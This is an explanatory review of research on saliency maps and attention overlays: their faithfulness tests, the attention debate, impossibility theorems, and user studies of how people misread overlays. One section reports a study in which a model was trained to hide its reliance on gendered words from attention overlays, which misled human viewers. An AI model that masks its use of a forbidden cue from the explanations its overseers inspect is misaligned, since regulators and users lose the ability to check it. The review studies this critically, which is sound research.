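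Their second objection is that a faithful map can stay partly the same after randomisation. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after. Many modern networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer changes the output only partly. Binder and colleagues found that some methods with poor randomisation results, including Guided Backprop, did much better than plain gradients on a test that covers image regions in order of importance and measures how much the output falls.

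Both critiques are compatible with the idea that a map independent of the model cannot explain it, but they undermine the use of the test to rank methods. Failing the test is a warning, though the cause may lie in the pictures or the network, and passing it is little evidence in a method's favour. Researchers still use it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to models that draw boxes around objects. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the first test on a new method whose maps can look like an edge detector's output. On 100 images, maps from the trained and the fully randomised network had a correlation of 0.28, and the overlap between the regions they selected was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rules out a pure edge detector, but two unrelated maps would score just as low, so the result cannot establish that the selected pixels are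 the right ones.

### Maps that change when the output does not

The opposite fault is a map that shifts although the model's output has stayed nearly the same. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trace it to curvature. For a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), they show that the gradient map for an input x and the map for a slightly altered input x′ differ by at most

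(largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

A gradient map shows the slope of the model's output. That slope can change a lot between two points even when the output changes little, as on a path with small bumps.

Developers can partly reduce this problem through training. Bhusal and colleagues trained image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures, which made the gradient maps sparser and steadier when they added noise to the input. However, the maps became less stable when measured against changes in the output. Smoothing the network's inner feature maps recovered some of that stability. Accuracy fell sharply. On one set of everyday photographs, it dropped from 96 per cent to 71 after training on altered pictures, and to 67 with smoothing added. The cleaner maps therefore come from a different, less accurate model and cannot be used to explain the one a company already runs.

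### The dispute over attention

A model uses attention weights in its computation, but *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged the view that this lets them avoid these problems. Jain and Wallace worked mostly with attention layers on top of recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory along.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with other measures of importance, such as gradients. If these methods all reveal what matters, they should roughly agree. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) summarizes the finding that attention weights and the other measures do not necessarily correlate strongly. Jain and Wallace then searched for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found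 them.

Suppose a film review contains the words "brilliant" and "moving", each with a vector value of 2, and every other word has a value of 0. If their attention weights are 0.8 and 0.1, the attention layer outputs 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.8. Swapping the two weights also gives 1.8, so the overlay highlights "moving" instead of "brilliant" while the prediction stays the same. In a recurrent network, it is even easier to swap weights without changing the prediction, because each word's vector already contains information from neighbouring words. Jain and Wallace concluded that a particular set of weights cannot count as the explanation for a prediction.

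Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this experiment detached the attention weights from the model. A trained network computes its attention from the text, using the same parameters for every text. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, and there may be no model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished *an* explanation from *the* explanation. A second explanation does not make the first one false, and in the example both words are positive.

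They added their own test, in which a simpler network uses the attention weights as a fixed guide. If learned weights contain real information about which words matter, they should help that network more than the artificial alternatives do. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the alternatives performed less reliably.

Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weights to zero and counted how many they had to remove before the model's decision changed. They often had to remove too many to credit the decision to the brightest words, according to Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) adds that rankings that combined each weight with its gradient predicted importance better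 than the weights alone. Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone should try to make attention faithful when saliency measures already existed. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions this question but does not settle it.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and gives attention weights to the sentences of the case. The paper defends the weights as "at least some partial transparency", but it also reports a test that removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks whether the prediction changes. The test is needed because the weights alone do not show whether the highlighted sentences affect the prediction.

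*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. In the hardest cases, attention to the mention of the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 both times. An overlay made from these averages would look the same whether the model followed the instruction or broke it. Averaging over heads could have hidden a difference confined to a few of them, but a designer who wants a single picture also has to average or merge heads in some way. The paper treats attention as a signal of routing, which is close to where the dispute over attention has settled. Attention weights record how a layer mixes its inputs, and separate evidence is needed to show what the model did with the mixture.

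### Attention that hides a cue

Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can also train a model to produce misleading attention overlays. They chose words the model was not supposed to rely on, such as words revealing a person's gender in a task about occupations. During training, they rewarded the model both for predicting correctly and for keeping its attention off these words. The model still depended on the words, but its attention moved elsewhere and its accuracy fell surprisingly little. Information from the words can reach the output by other routes, such as the vectors of neighbouring words.

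They then showed the overlays to people. Because the relevant words were pale, participants tended to conclude that a gender-biased model did not use gender. Participants also found these maps more believable as explanations than maps made with Wiegreffe and Pinter's different method of manipulating attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection does not apply here, because the model really computes these weights. An overlay from a developer who wants approval therefore cannot show a regulator or buyer that the model does not rely on a forbidden cue, even if the software draws the weights correctly. Changing the gendered words and running the model again is a more direct check.

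### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Tests of individual methods cannot rule out that a better method would work. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) answers part of this question for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is *linear* if the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. The theorems also assume a class of models flexible enough to behave in many ways near one input, a condition neural networks easily meet.

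A person who sees only the scores may therefore be unable to do better than random guessing about how the model behaves near that input. This includes questions that affected people care about, such as whether the model relies on a spurious cue or what a refused applicant should change.

A model with one input is enough to show why. The input, x, is an applicant's savings in units of 10,000 dollars. The applicant has x = 1, and the baseline is x = 0.

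- Model A computes f(x) = x.
- Model B computes f(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and f(x) = 3 − 2x after that.

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant. Since savings are the only input, any complete method must give savings a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. The applicant now asks whether saving a little more would help. At x = 1.1, model A returns 1.1 and model B returns 0.8, so saving more would help under A but not under B. Because the overlays are identical, any rule for answering this from the overlay alone will be wrong about one of the models. Linearity helps extend the argument to models with many inputs.

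The theorems describe what can happen within a flexible class of models, not how often trained models behave like B. They also do not cover methods that are not complete, such as raw gradients, Grad-CAM and attention weights. The raw gradient at x = 1 is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, which correctly answers the applicant's question for small changes but not for large ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what someone wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out, which would take one extra run for the applicant.

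### Changing the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen applied this kind of check to game-playing agents. Researchers had been using saliency maps to explain how agents behaved in Atari games, usually without further experiments. Atrey and colleagues turned such explanations into predictions, then used editable versions of the games to change whatever the agent was said to be attending to.

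In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel and send the ball through it. The saliency maps highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it. If so, the highlighting should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways and mirrored it, and found that the highlighting did not consistently follow the tunnel but appeared to depend on where the bricks were on the screen.

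In Amidar, the player walks around a board while enemies patrol it. The maps highlighted the displayed score, which could suggest that the agent used it to track its progress. Altering the displayed score made the agent play worse, by amounts that varied with the alteration, but the maps stayed much the same. A third claim was that brightness on an enemy meant the agent was monitoring it as it approached. When enemies were moved closer or further away, their distance had at most a very weak relation to their brightness.

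The tests supported only a modest part of these explanations. The displayed score did affect how the agent played, as the map had suggested, but the proposed reason did not follow from the map, and the results for the tunnel and the enemies were not as expected. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which someone then has to test. The study covers two games and an older kind of agent, but its method is still the relevant one for anyone who wants to infer an agent's goal from a saliency map, because it involves changing the agent's environment and observing both its behavior and the map.

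### Where, but not what

Even a map that passes every test and marks exactly the pixels that influenced the output shows only where those pixels are. Location can still be informative. When Yona and Greenfeld trained networks on digits with added shapes, the highlighted object showed whether a network was trained to recognise the digit or the shape. But a third network, trained to classify the digit as odd or even, would also have to use the digit's pixels. Its map could closely resemble the digit-recognition network's map, although the two networks extract different information and serve different purposes.

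An enemy, like the red door in the invented game, has several properties in the same place on the screen. Blurring the enemy removes its colour, shape, position and movement at once. Finding out which one the agent responds to requires changing them separately, for example by recolouring the enemy without changing its path.

An overlay can also fail to show the direction of an agent's response. Suppose two agents each have one output for approaching and one for retreating. With the enemy blurred, both outputs are 0 for both agents. With the enemy visible, the first agent's outputs are 2 and 0, so it attacks, and the second agent's are 0 and 2, so it flees. The formula of Greydanus and colleagues gives ½ × 2² = 2 for both agents, so the overlay highlights the enemy equally brightly.

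A signed map of the difference between approaching and retreating would separate these two agents, with +2 for one and −2 for the other. It would not identify a third agent, which retreats because the keys in training were always on the side away from the enemy. This agent seeks keys and uses the enemy's position to find them, but its outputs, and therefore its map, can match those of the agent that flees to stay alive. To tell the key-seeking agent from the fleeing one, we would have to test them in a maze where the safe move differs from the move towards a key.

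## How non-specialists read an overlay

Viewers can misread an overlay even when it is completely faithful to the model. To separate these misreadings from errors in the attribution method, researchers have assigned shades at random or used models simple enough to explain exactly.

### Colours on words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words in different strengths of red. The red supposedly showed how much each word had mattered to a model that decides whether a review is positive or negative. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

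The shades were in fact random and differed between participants, so long words, for example, were no redder on average than short ones. No rating is correct for a particular shade of red, so Schuff and colleagues looked for factors that affected the ratings but should not have. If people rated a long word higher than a short word of the same shade, they were responding to its length. The researchers estimated the effect of each factor from about 7,500 ratings, using a statistical analysis that allowed for people who rate everything high.

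The colour's shade had by far the strongest effect on participants' ratings, but the ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Longer words have larger coloured boxes, which may make them look more important. Participants gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and their ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences. They also gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning, which suggests that they partly answered the easier question of how much the word would have mattered to them.

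Participants also compared each word with the rest of its sentence. One counted four levels of red, found that "Absolutely" had the third darkest, and so gave it a 3. Someone who reads the shades only as a ranking will not notice when a program has scaled a map of weak values to fill the full range of colours.

Some comments show confusion. One participant couldn't see why a full stop would matter and gave it a 3, although it was red. Others treated very pale words as if they had no colour. One wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" a pale surname, although a pale shade means a small score, not zero.

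Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. In a third study, 60 new participants rated English reviews shaded by applying Integrated Gradients to a real model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test of 100 people on 150 Wikipedia sentences, again with a fact-checking task. Of these people, 64 saw random shades and 36 saw shades computed with SHAP.

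| Influence on ratings, apart from the shade | English reviews, random shades | German sentences, random shades | English reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Position in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
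| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Word's grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |

In the table, "No" means only that the study found no statistically significant effect. Word length is the only distortion that appeared every time. The others seem to depend on the language, the task or the sample, so a designer can't assume that the same distortions will appear in a new product.

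The Wikipedia study mainly examined whether the shading of one word changes how important the next word looks, such as whether red on "New" affects "York" in a sentence about a company based in New York. Jacovi and colleagues classed two adjacent words as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often. When shades were random, a moderately red word was rated more important if the word to its left was redder and belonged to the same phrase. Outside phrases, a redder neighbour on either side made the word seem less important.

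The random shade of "New" contained no information about "York", so letting it affect how one reads "York" could only add error, though doing so may seem reasonable because the two words name one place. With SHAP shades the pattern changed, and both kinds of effect came from the neighbour on the right within a phrase. The study therefore shows that neighbouring words matter, but it doesn't give designers a rule for predicting the direction of the effect in a new text.

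### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Image overlays raise a similar problem with shape and extent. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) compared three ways of drawing the same Grad-CAM scores. A *mask* shows only the regions above a cut-off and gives them all equal weight. *Contours* join points with the same score, like height lines on a map. A *heatmap* colours every point on a continuous scale.

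Each of the 90 participants worked with one type of drawing and judged 60 images. For each image, they saw nine versions of the overlay with different display settings, such as higher or lower cut-offs, and selected all those that captured a given object well. Zhao and colleagues asked them to check whether the colour covered the object, stayed within it, and included its most characteristic parts. The researchers deliberately chose imperfect maps. A third covered too much, a third too little, and a third overlapped the object only partly.

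On average, participants accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered too much and 2.4 when it covered too little. For maps that covered too much, they accepted 4.2 versions with contours, 3.9 with heatmaps and 2.6 with masks. People could discount the weaker regions around the object with contours and heatmaps, but a mask shows those regions as equally important. Participants rated contours as more mentally demanding than heatmaps.

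This tolerance could lead someone looking for a spurious cue to miss it. Suppose a map for "cow" covers the cow and much of the pasture. These participants would often accept it, even though the pasture may be something the model should not rely on. Zhao and colleagues asked whether the map matched the object, not what the model had used, so it is still unknown how often viewers would miss such a cue.

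The choice of cut-off adds to the risk. When maps covered too much, participants preferred higher cut-offs, which hide the excess. A designer who adjusts the display until viewers find it convincing could remove the coloured pasture without changing the model.

### Reading the map against one's own explanation

Viewers also bring expectations about the model. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposed that people start by assuming the model will judge as they would, which is called *belief projection*, and then compare the overlay with the explanation they would have given. Someone who would identify a dog by its head expects the overlay to highlight the head when the model answers "dog". If the highlight is elsewhere, she starts to suspect that the model gave a different answer.

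The theory expresses this as an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let x be the image, e the overlay and c a label the model may have chosen. After seeing the overlay, the viewer's belief that the model chose c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

The sum runs over all the labels under consideration. P(c | x) is what the viewer believed before she saw the overlay. The other factor, p(e | c, x), measures how well the overlay fits the explanation she would have given for that label:

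p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − sim)]

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the overlay and the map she would have drawn for label c. It is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The number λ determines how quickly a mismatch counts against a label.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, and the model has answered either "dog" or "sofa". The viewer sees mainly a dog, so she gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "sofa" 0.2. The overlay lies mostly on the cushions. Its similarity to her own map is 0.2 for "dog" and 0.7 for "sofa". With λ = 4, the overlay multiplies the odds of "sofa" by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. Her probability for "sofa" rises to 0.2 × 7.4 / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8), or about 0.65.

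On this theory, an overlay can change a viewer's mind only if she would mark different regions to explain the alternative labels. If the labels are two breeds of cat and she would mark the same region for both, the overlay is equally similar to both of her explanations, so she keeps her original belief.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs. An image classifier had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given, and one of the two was always the photograph's true label. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. To find out what explanations people themselves would have given, the researchers asked 137 others to outline the important regions for one label or the other, and averaged the outlines.

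Without maps, participants chose the true label 73 per cent of the time, although the classifier had been wrong on two thirds of the images. This fits belief projection, but people who assume AI is usually right would make the same choices. The maps improved predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and worsened them by about 3 points when it was right. For 33 of the 89 images, the group with maps did worse than the group without.

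The formula reproduced this pattern, including cases in which a map misled people. Across images, its predictions correlated with participants' results at 0.86. Part of this correlation comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from the group without maps, but adding the comparison with people's outlines improved the predictions. The outlines came from other people, so the result describes an average viewer and is weaker evidence of how any one person reads a map.

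According to the theory, plausible maps are so persuasive because a map that resembles the viewer's own explanation confirms her belief that the model agrees with her, whether or not the map is faithful. The theory would also apply to games, although the experiment covered only image labels. A player who watches enemies to escape them may take a highlighted enemy as a sign that the agent is fleeing too.

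### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

Reading an explanation well includes noticing which questions it leaves open. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79 per cent of whom had no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. They saw explanations of models that estimate a person's risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exact, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused the participants' errors.

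The study used four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart with the overall importance of each measurement
- a plot of how the prediction for one person changes with two of the measurements
- a sentence about the smallest change that would alter a person's result
- the model itself, as a diagram or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For instance, one statement about the bar chart was that a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how important each measurement was but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk.

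Participants did fairly well on questions about what the explanations contained, answering correctly 85 per cent of the time for the two-measurement plot, 68 per cent for the bar chart, 53 per cent for the sentence and 50 per cent for the model itself. They did much worse on questions about information that was missing. Even for the sentence, where they did best, only 39 per cent recognised that they could not infer the answer, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing among three options.

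Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to over-read easy explanations, because the bar chart and the plot were the easiest to understand and people did poorly on what these left out. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants did better on the sentence than on the other three, but they also over-read the model itself, which was hard to understand. A safer conclusion is that understanding what an explanation contains does little to stop people from inventing the rest. Participants who scored well on statements about what an explanation contained were not significantly better on statements about what it left out.

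The study used no image overlays, but its BMI example applies closely to them. An overlay made from absolute values, or from the squared changes that Greydanus and colleagues compute for games, also shows how much each part of the image matters but not in which direction it affects the output. A viewer who assumes a direction makes the same mistake as the participants who thought that a higher BMI must mean higher risk.

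People also generalize too far from explanations. Xuan and colleagues mention an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users drew conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single predictions. Viewers can easily do the same with an overlay on one game frame, because they want to know what the agent does in general.

### Feeling sure

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one understands something much more deeply than one does. Xuan and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each answer. When questions were about information the explanations contained, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered incorrectly. When the information was missing, people who read too much into the bar chart or the model itself were more confident than people who noticed the information wasn't there. The difference was not significant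 for the other two explanations.

Some of this difference may come from the wording of the answers. Someone who chooses "cannot infer" has just admitted to not knowing something, and may report lower confidence for that reason alone. Still, a developer would learn little by asking users how sure they are, because the most confident users may include those who made up the missing information.

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, found a similar gap with image heatmaps. They showed 455 crowdworkers 16 pictures with heatmaps and asked whether the model's prediction for each was correct. The participants were right 51.4 per cent of the time, close to chance, yet their average confidence was 73 per cent. However, 58 per cent claimed intermediate or advanced experience with explaining AI, so the sample was not purely lay.

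Accuracy may have been low because participants misread the heatmaps, or because the heatmaps contained too little information to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Labarta and colleagues did not separate these explanations. Either way, participants felt they had learned more than they had, which can lead to overreliance.

### What better colours and charts changed

Labarta and colleagues tested a model of understanding called CUE, for "cognitive understanding of explanations". It divides the viewer's work into perceiving the marks, making sense of them and relating them to what the AI system did. These tasks correspond to an explanation's *legibility*, *readability* and *interpretability*, respectively. For example, pale yellow on white is illegible because it is hard to see, while a large tree diagram may be legible but too complicated to follow.

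To vary legibility, Labarta and colleagues used three colour scales. BWR and Coolwarm are common scales that run from blue to red, while Cividis is one its designers optimised for people with colour vision deficiency. Seventy-eight participants reported a visual impairment, including 55 who reported colour blindness. The choice of scale made no significant difference to accuracy, but accuracy was so close to chance that a difference would have been hard to detect.

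Participants with an impairment were less confident than the others and found the task more effortful and less efficient. Cividis did not close these gaps. The gap in confidence was 0.30 with BWR, 0.46 with Cividis and 0.52 with Coolwarm, on a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (complete separation). The exact order is doubtful because the Cividis and Coolwarm figures probably come from far fewer answers. Their reported significance levels are much weaker than gaps this large should produce with 455 people.

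The study does not support the idea that an accessible colour scale is enough to make heatmaps accessible. It provides weaker evidence for the CUE model. Accuracy was near chance, which gives no reason to think that participants interpreted the heatmaps successfully, yet Labarta and colleagues infer from the unchanged accuracy that interpretation remained stable while perception became harder.

For text, Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study, in which each participant rated 50 sentences with each type of display. The first replaced the coloured boxes with a bar above each word. All bars have the same width, so a word's length no longer affects the size of its mark. This almost eliminated the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues had also expected the bars' visible top and bottom to stop people from judging words relative to one another, but it did not.

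The second remedy was to correct the colours. Schuff and colleagues used the results of their first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated ones redder. Ratings no longer drifted over the session. But the drift with ordinary colours was not statistically significant in this study either, so there may have been little drift to correct. The correction also replaced the effect of word length with a different one of similar size.

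Correcting the colours can give two words with the same score different shades, which will mislead anyone who reads the colours accurately. Neither remedy removed most of the other distortions. Schuff and colleagues suspect that distortions caused by people's own opinions vary too much between individuals for a single correction to work.

More information affected belief projection somewhat. In an earlier experiment, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) compared 76 people who saw only the picture in question with 66 who were given example images from both candidate categories and saw saliency maps on all the pictures.

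| Share of correct predictions about the classifier | Picture only | With examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The examples and maps made people more willing to expect a mistake, including when there was none. Even with this help, they foresaw fewer than half of the classifier's errors, although there were only two labels to choose from. Whether the maps used bright colours or blurred the unimportant parts of the picture made no significant difference.

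Maps helped people spot errors in familiar categories, and examples helped them predict correct classifications in unfamiliar ones. This fits the theory, because a viewer can only find a highlighted region odd if she knows where she would have looked herself, and someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart doesn't know where to look.

### Practice and instructions

There is less evidence on whether teaching people to read overlays helps. Schuff and colleagues gave no practice round because they wanted to see how ratings changed with experience. In the German study, ratings rose during the first half of the 150 sentences and then levelled off. This suggests that people need to see many coloured sentences before they use the rating scale consistently, more than someone who checks an overlay once or twice would see. Participants also received no feedback, so their ratings could become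 more consistent without becoming more accurate.

Clear instructions did not prevent the other errors. Zhao and colleagues told participants to check that the colour was limited to the object and required them to pass a test on four clear cases, but participants still tolerated maps that covered too much. Xuan and colleagues put a short description next to every explanation. The one for the plot stated that all other measurements stayed the same, but people still read too much into the plot. All participants in each study received the same guidance, so the errors might have been worse without it.

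Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. For a game overlay, that could mean a note that brightness does not show whether the agent is approaching or avoiding an object, next to a recording of what the agent does when someone moves the object. The study did not test whether such a warning would help, because its descriptions explained how to read each chart but did not list the conclusions the chart could not support.

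## Whether overlays help people predict a model and notice its faults

People may misread parts of an overlay and still do better with it than without it. Researchers can test this with tasks that have right answers. In *forward prediction*, participants study explanations of some of a model's outputs and then predict what the model will do with new inputs. In fault-finding tasks, researchers build a defect into a model and ask participants to judge the model. Other experiments ask people to make a decision, such as a diagnosis, with the model's help, and record how often they accept its wrong answers.

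### Sixty-eight studies of performance

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. Each study had to use a real attribution method on a real neural network that classified images or did a similar task, compare the maps with something else, and measure people's performance, such as their accuracy or speed. Müller left out studies of text, video and simulated systems, and did not count trust ratings or measures of understanding or mental models. The review therefore covers people's predictions of what an AI will answer, but not their accounts of what it is doing, which would be closer to judging its goal.

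Müller set no minimum quality standard for the studies, and only 52.9 per cent of them reported a statistical analysis of performance. At least 61.8 per cent worked with laypeople and 8.8 per cent with domain experts.

Forty-seven studies compared giving people maps with giving them no explanation. Maps improved performance in 26 studies, had no effect in 33 and made performance worse in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can find a gain in one condition and a loss in another. They also don't include effect sizes, so Müller advises against drawing strong conclusions from them.

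The results differ by task. When people judged the AI, for example by predicting its answer or deciding whether to recommend it, maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong. When they judged the image, for example by saying whether a scan showed a disease, maps helped only when the AI was right. This is plausible because a viewer who sees colour on the grass behind a cow learns that the classifier may fail elsewhere, whereas a physician who sees colour on healthy tissue looks in the wrong place. The belief-projection experiments showed the same pattern for judgements of the AI.

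Maps do not help with every kind of error, however. Müller describes three experiments in which Colin and colleagues gave participants the same instruction, to predict a classifier's answer. Maps helped when the classifier had a bias to discover, such as relying on the background, and when it correctly separated two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help when it kept confusing two similar species of fox, probably because the maps for its right and wrong answers looked almost the same and so did not show why it confused the foxes' faces.

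The quality of the maps mattered surprisingly little. In one study, people estimating the ages of faces with an AI's help did as well with distorted maps as with normal ones. Müller's explanation is that in many experiments, knowing where the important pixels are doesn't help with the task. Someone guessing an age already knows to look at the wrinkles, but needs to know how many years they indicate.

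### Predicting a classifier's answers

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. All had a technical background, though not necessarily in machine learning. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones from the network's training data. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half the participants also saw a saliency map beside each example. Nobody saw a map for the photograph being tested, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples. Each correct prediction earned 50 pence.

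People with maps predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, against 55.1 per cent for people without them (p = 0.045). That is a gain of less than one correct prediction over 14 photographs. Confidence did not differ between the groups.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's errors. Across all groups, they correctly predicted its output for 79.4 per cent of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, 46.9 per cent of those in which it wrongly reported one, and 36.7 per cent of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, although the researchers had picked the photographs so that it was right on only 42.9 per cent. Alqaraawi and colleagues treat the differences between types of error as tentative because they did not fully vary the order of the tasks. They suggest that maps are of little use for misses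 because a map highlights evidence for a label. When a network misses a cat, it has found hardly any such evidence, so the map is nearly blank.

The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. In the groups with maps, 83.9 per cent of these features were things with a definite place on or near the animal, such as legs or ears. In the groups without maps, the share was 54.6 per cent, and for horses these participants mentioned the background and colour more often. Maps therefore drew attention to parts of the animal, possibly away from properties such as contrast or lighting, which can affect a network but have no single place in the image. Alqaraawi (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications*, reports further experiments and again concludes that maps improve predictions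 only moderately.

People can also learn a lot from a system's answers alone. Qi, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (2024), using a program that detects vehicles in street scenes. Their 68 participants predicted which vehicles the program would find and which other objects it would mistake for vehicles. They then studied 32 more scenes in which coloured boxes marked the program's hits, misses and false alarms. One group could also switch to saliency maps. Afterwards everyone made predictions for new scenes.

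With practice, both groups became better at predicting the program's false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the program's output, but not at predicting which vehicles it would miss. The maps made no significant difference to any of this, although a study of this size could have missed a small benefit. Participants' eye movements suggest that the maps added little because people already looked at the parts of the scene that mattered to the program. After the practice, both groups also stopped assuming that the program would perform as they did, but their estimates of its overall performance did not become more accurate.

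In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested three types of map on 166 graduates in information or communication technology. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, another Guided Backprop maps, and the third LIME maps, which pick out whole patches of an image. For each of 12 object classes, participants looked at three photographs with maps. They then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly.

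| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Share of wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than both other map types for estimating accuracy, but for single photographs it was significantly better only than LIME. Its lead may be partly due to the display, since only the Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph. Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so they could rank the three types but not show that any of them helped. Even an error rate of 37 per cent is hard to interpret, because a participant who ticked all six photographs every time would have been wrong exactly as often as the classifier, which for a good classifier could be less than 37 per cent of the time.

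Participants were much more satisfied than the accuracy of their predictions warranted. After two practice rounds, 96 per cent agreed they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with the maps. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups, although Guided Backprop had failed the weight-randomisation test that Grad-CAM passed.

Before today's vision-language models, researchers tried overlays on systems that answer questions about pictures. Of five such studies that asked people to judge how the system would perform, Müller found consistent benefits in one, no effect in one and mixed results in three. In one of the mixed studies, maps that people had rated highly improved their predictions of the system's answers, while poorly rated maps made the predictions worse than having no map. These systems gave short answers to single questions, so the results are weak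 evidence about overlays on a chatbot's paragraph-long description of a photograph.

### Noticing that a model is biased

Overlays often appeal to organisations because they might reveal a bias before a system does harm. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, tested this with face recognition. They trained a fair model on a balanced set of synthetic faces and two biased models on sets where either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people each made 32 comparisons between maps from two models.

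Participants choosing between the fair model and the one trained on dark-skinned faces only from the front picked the fair model 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When the alternative was the other biased model, they picked the biased model 58.1 per cent of the time (p = 0.005). That test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made several, so the preference for the biased model is less certain than the p-value suggests. Still, the maps did not reliably reveal the bias in either comparison, and participants' confidence did not indicate which model was fair.

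These models were biased because their training data lacked side views of some faces, which may explain the result. A map highlights only parts of the face on the screen, such as the eyes or the chin, so it cannot highlight photographs missing from that data.

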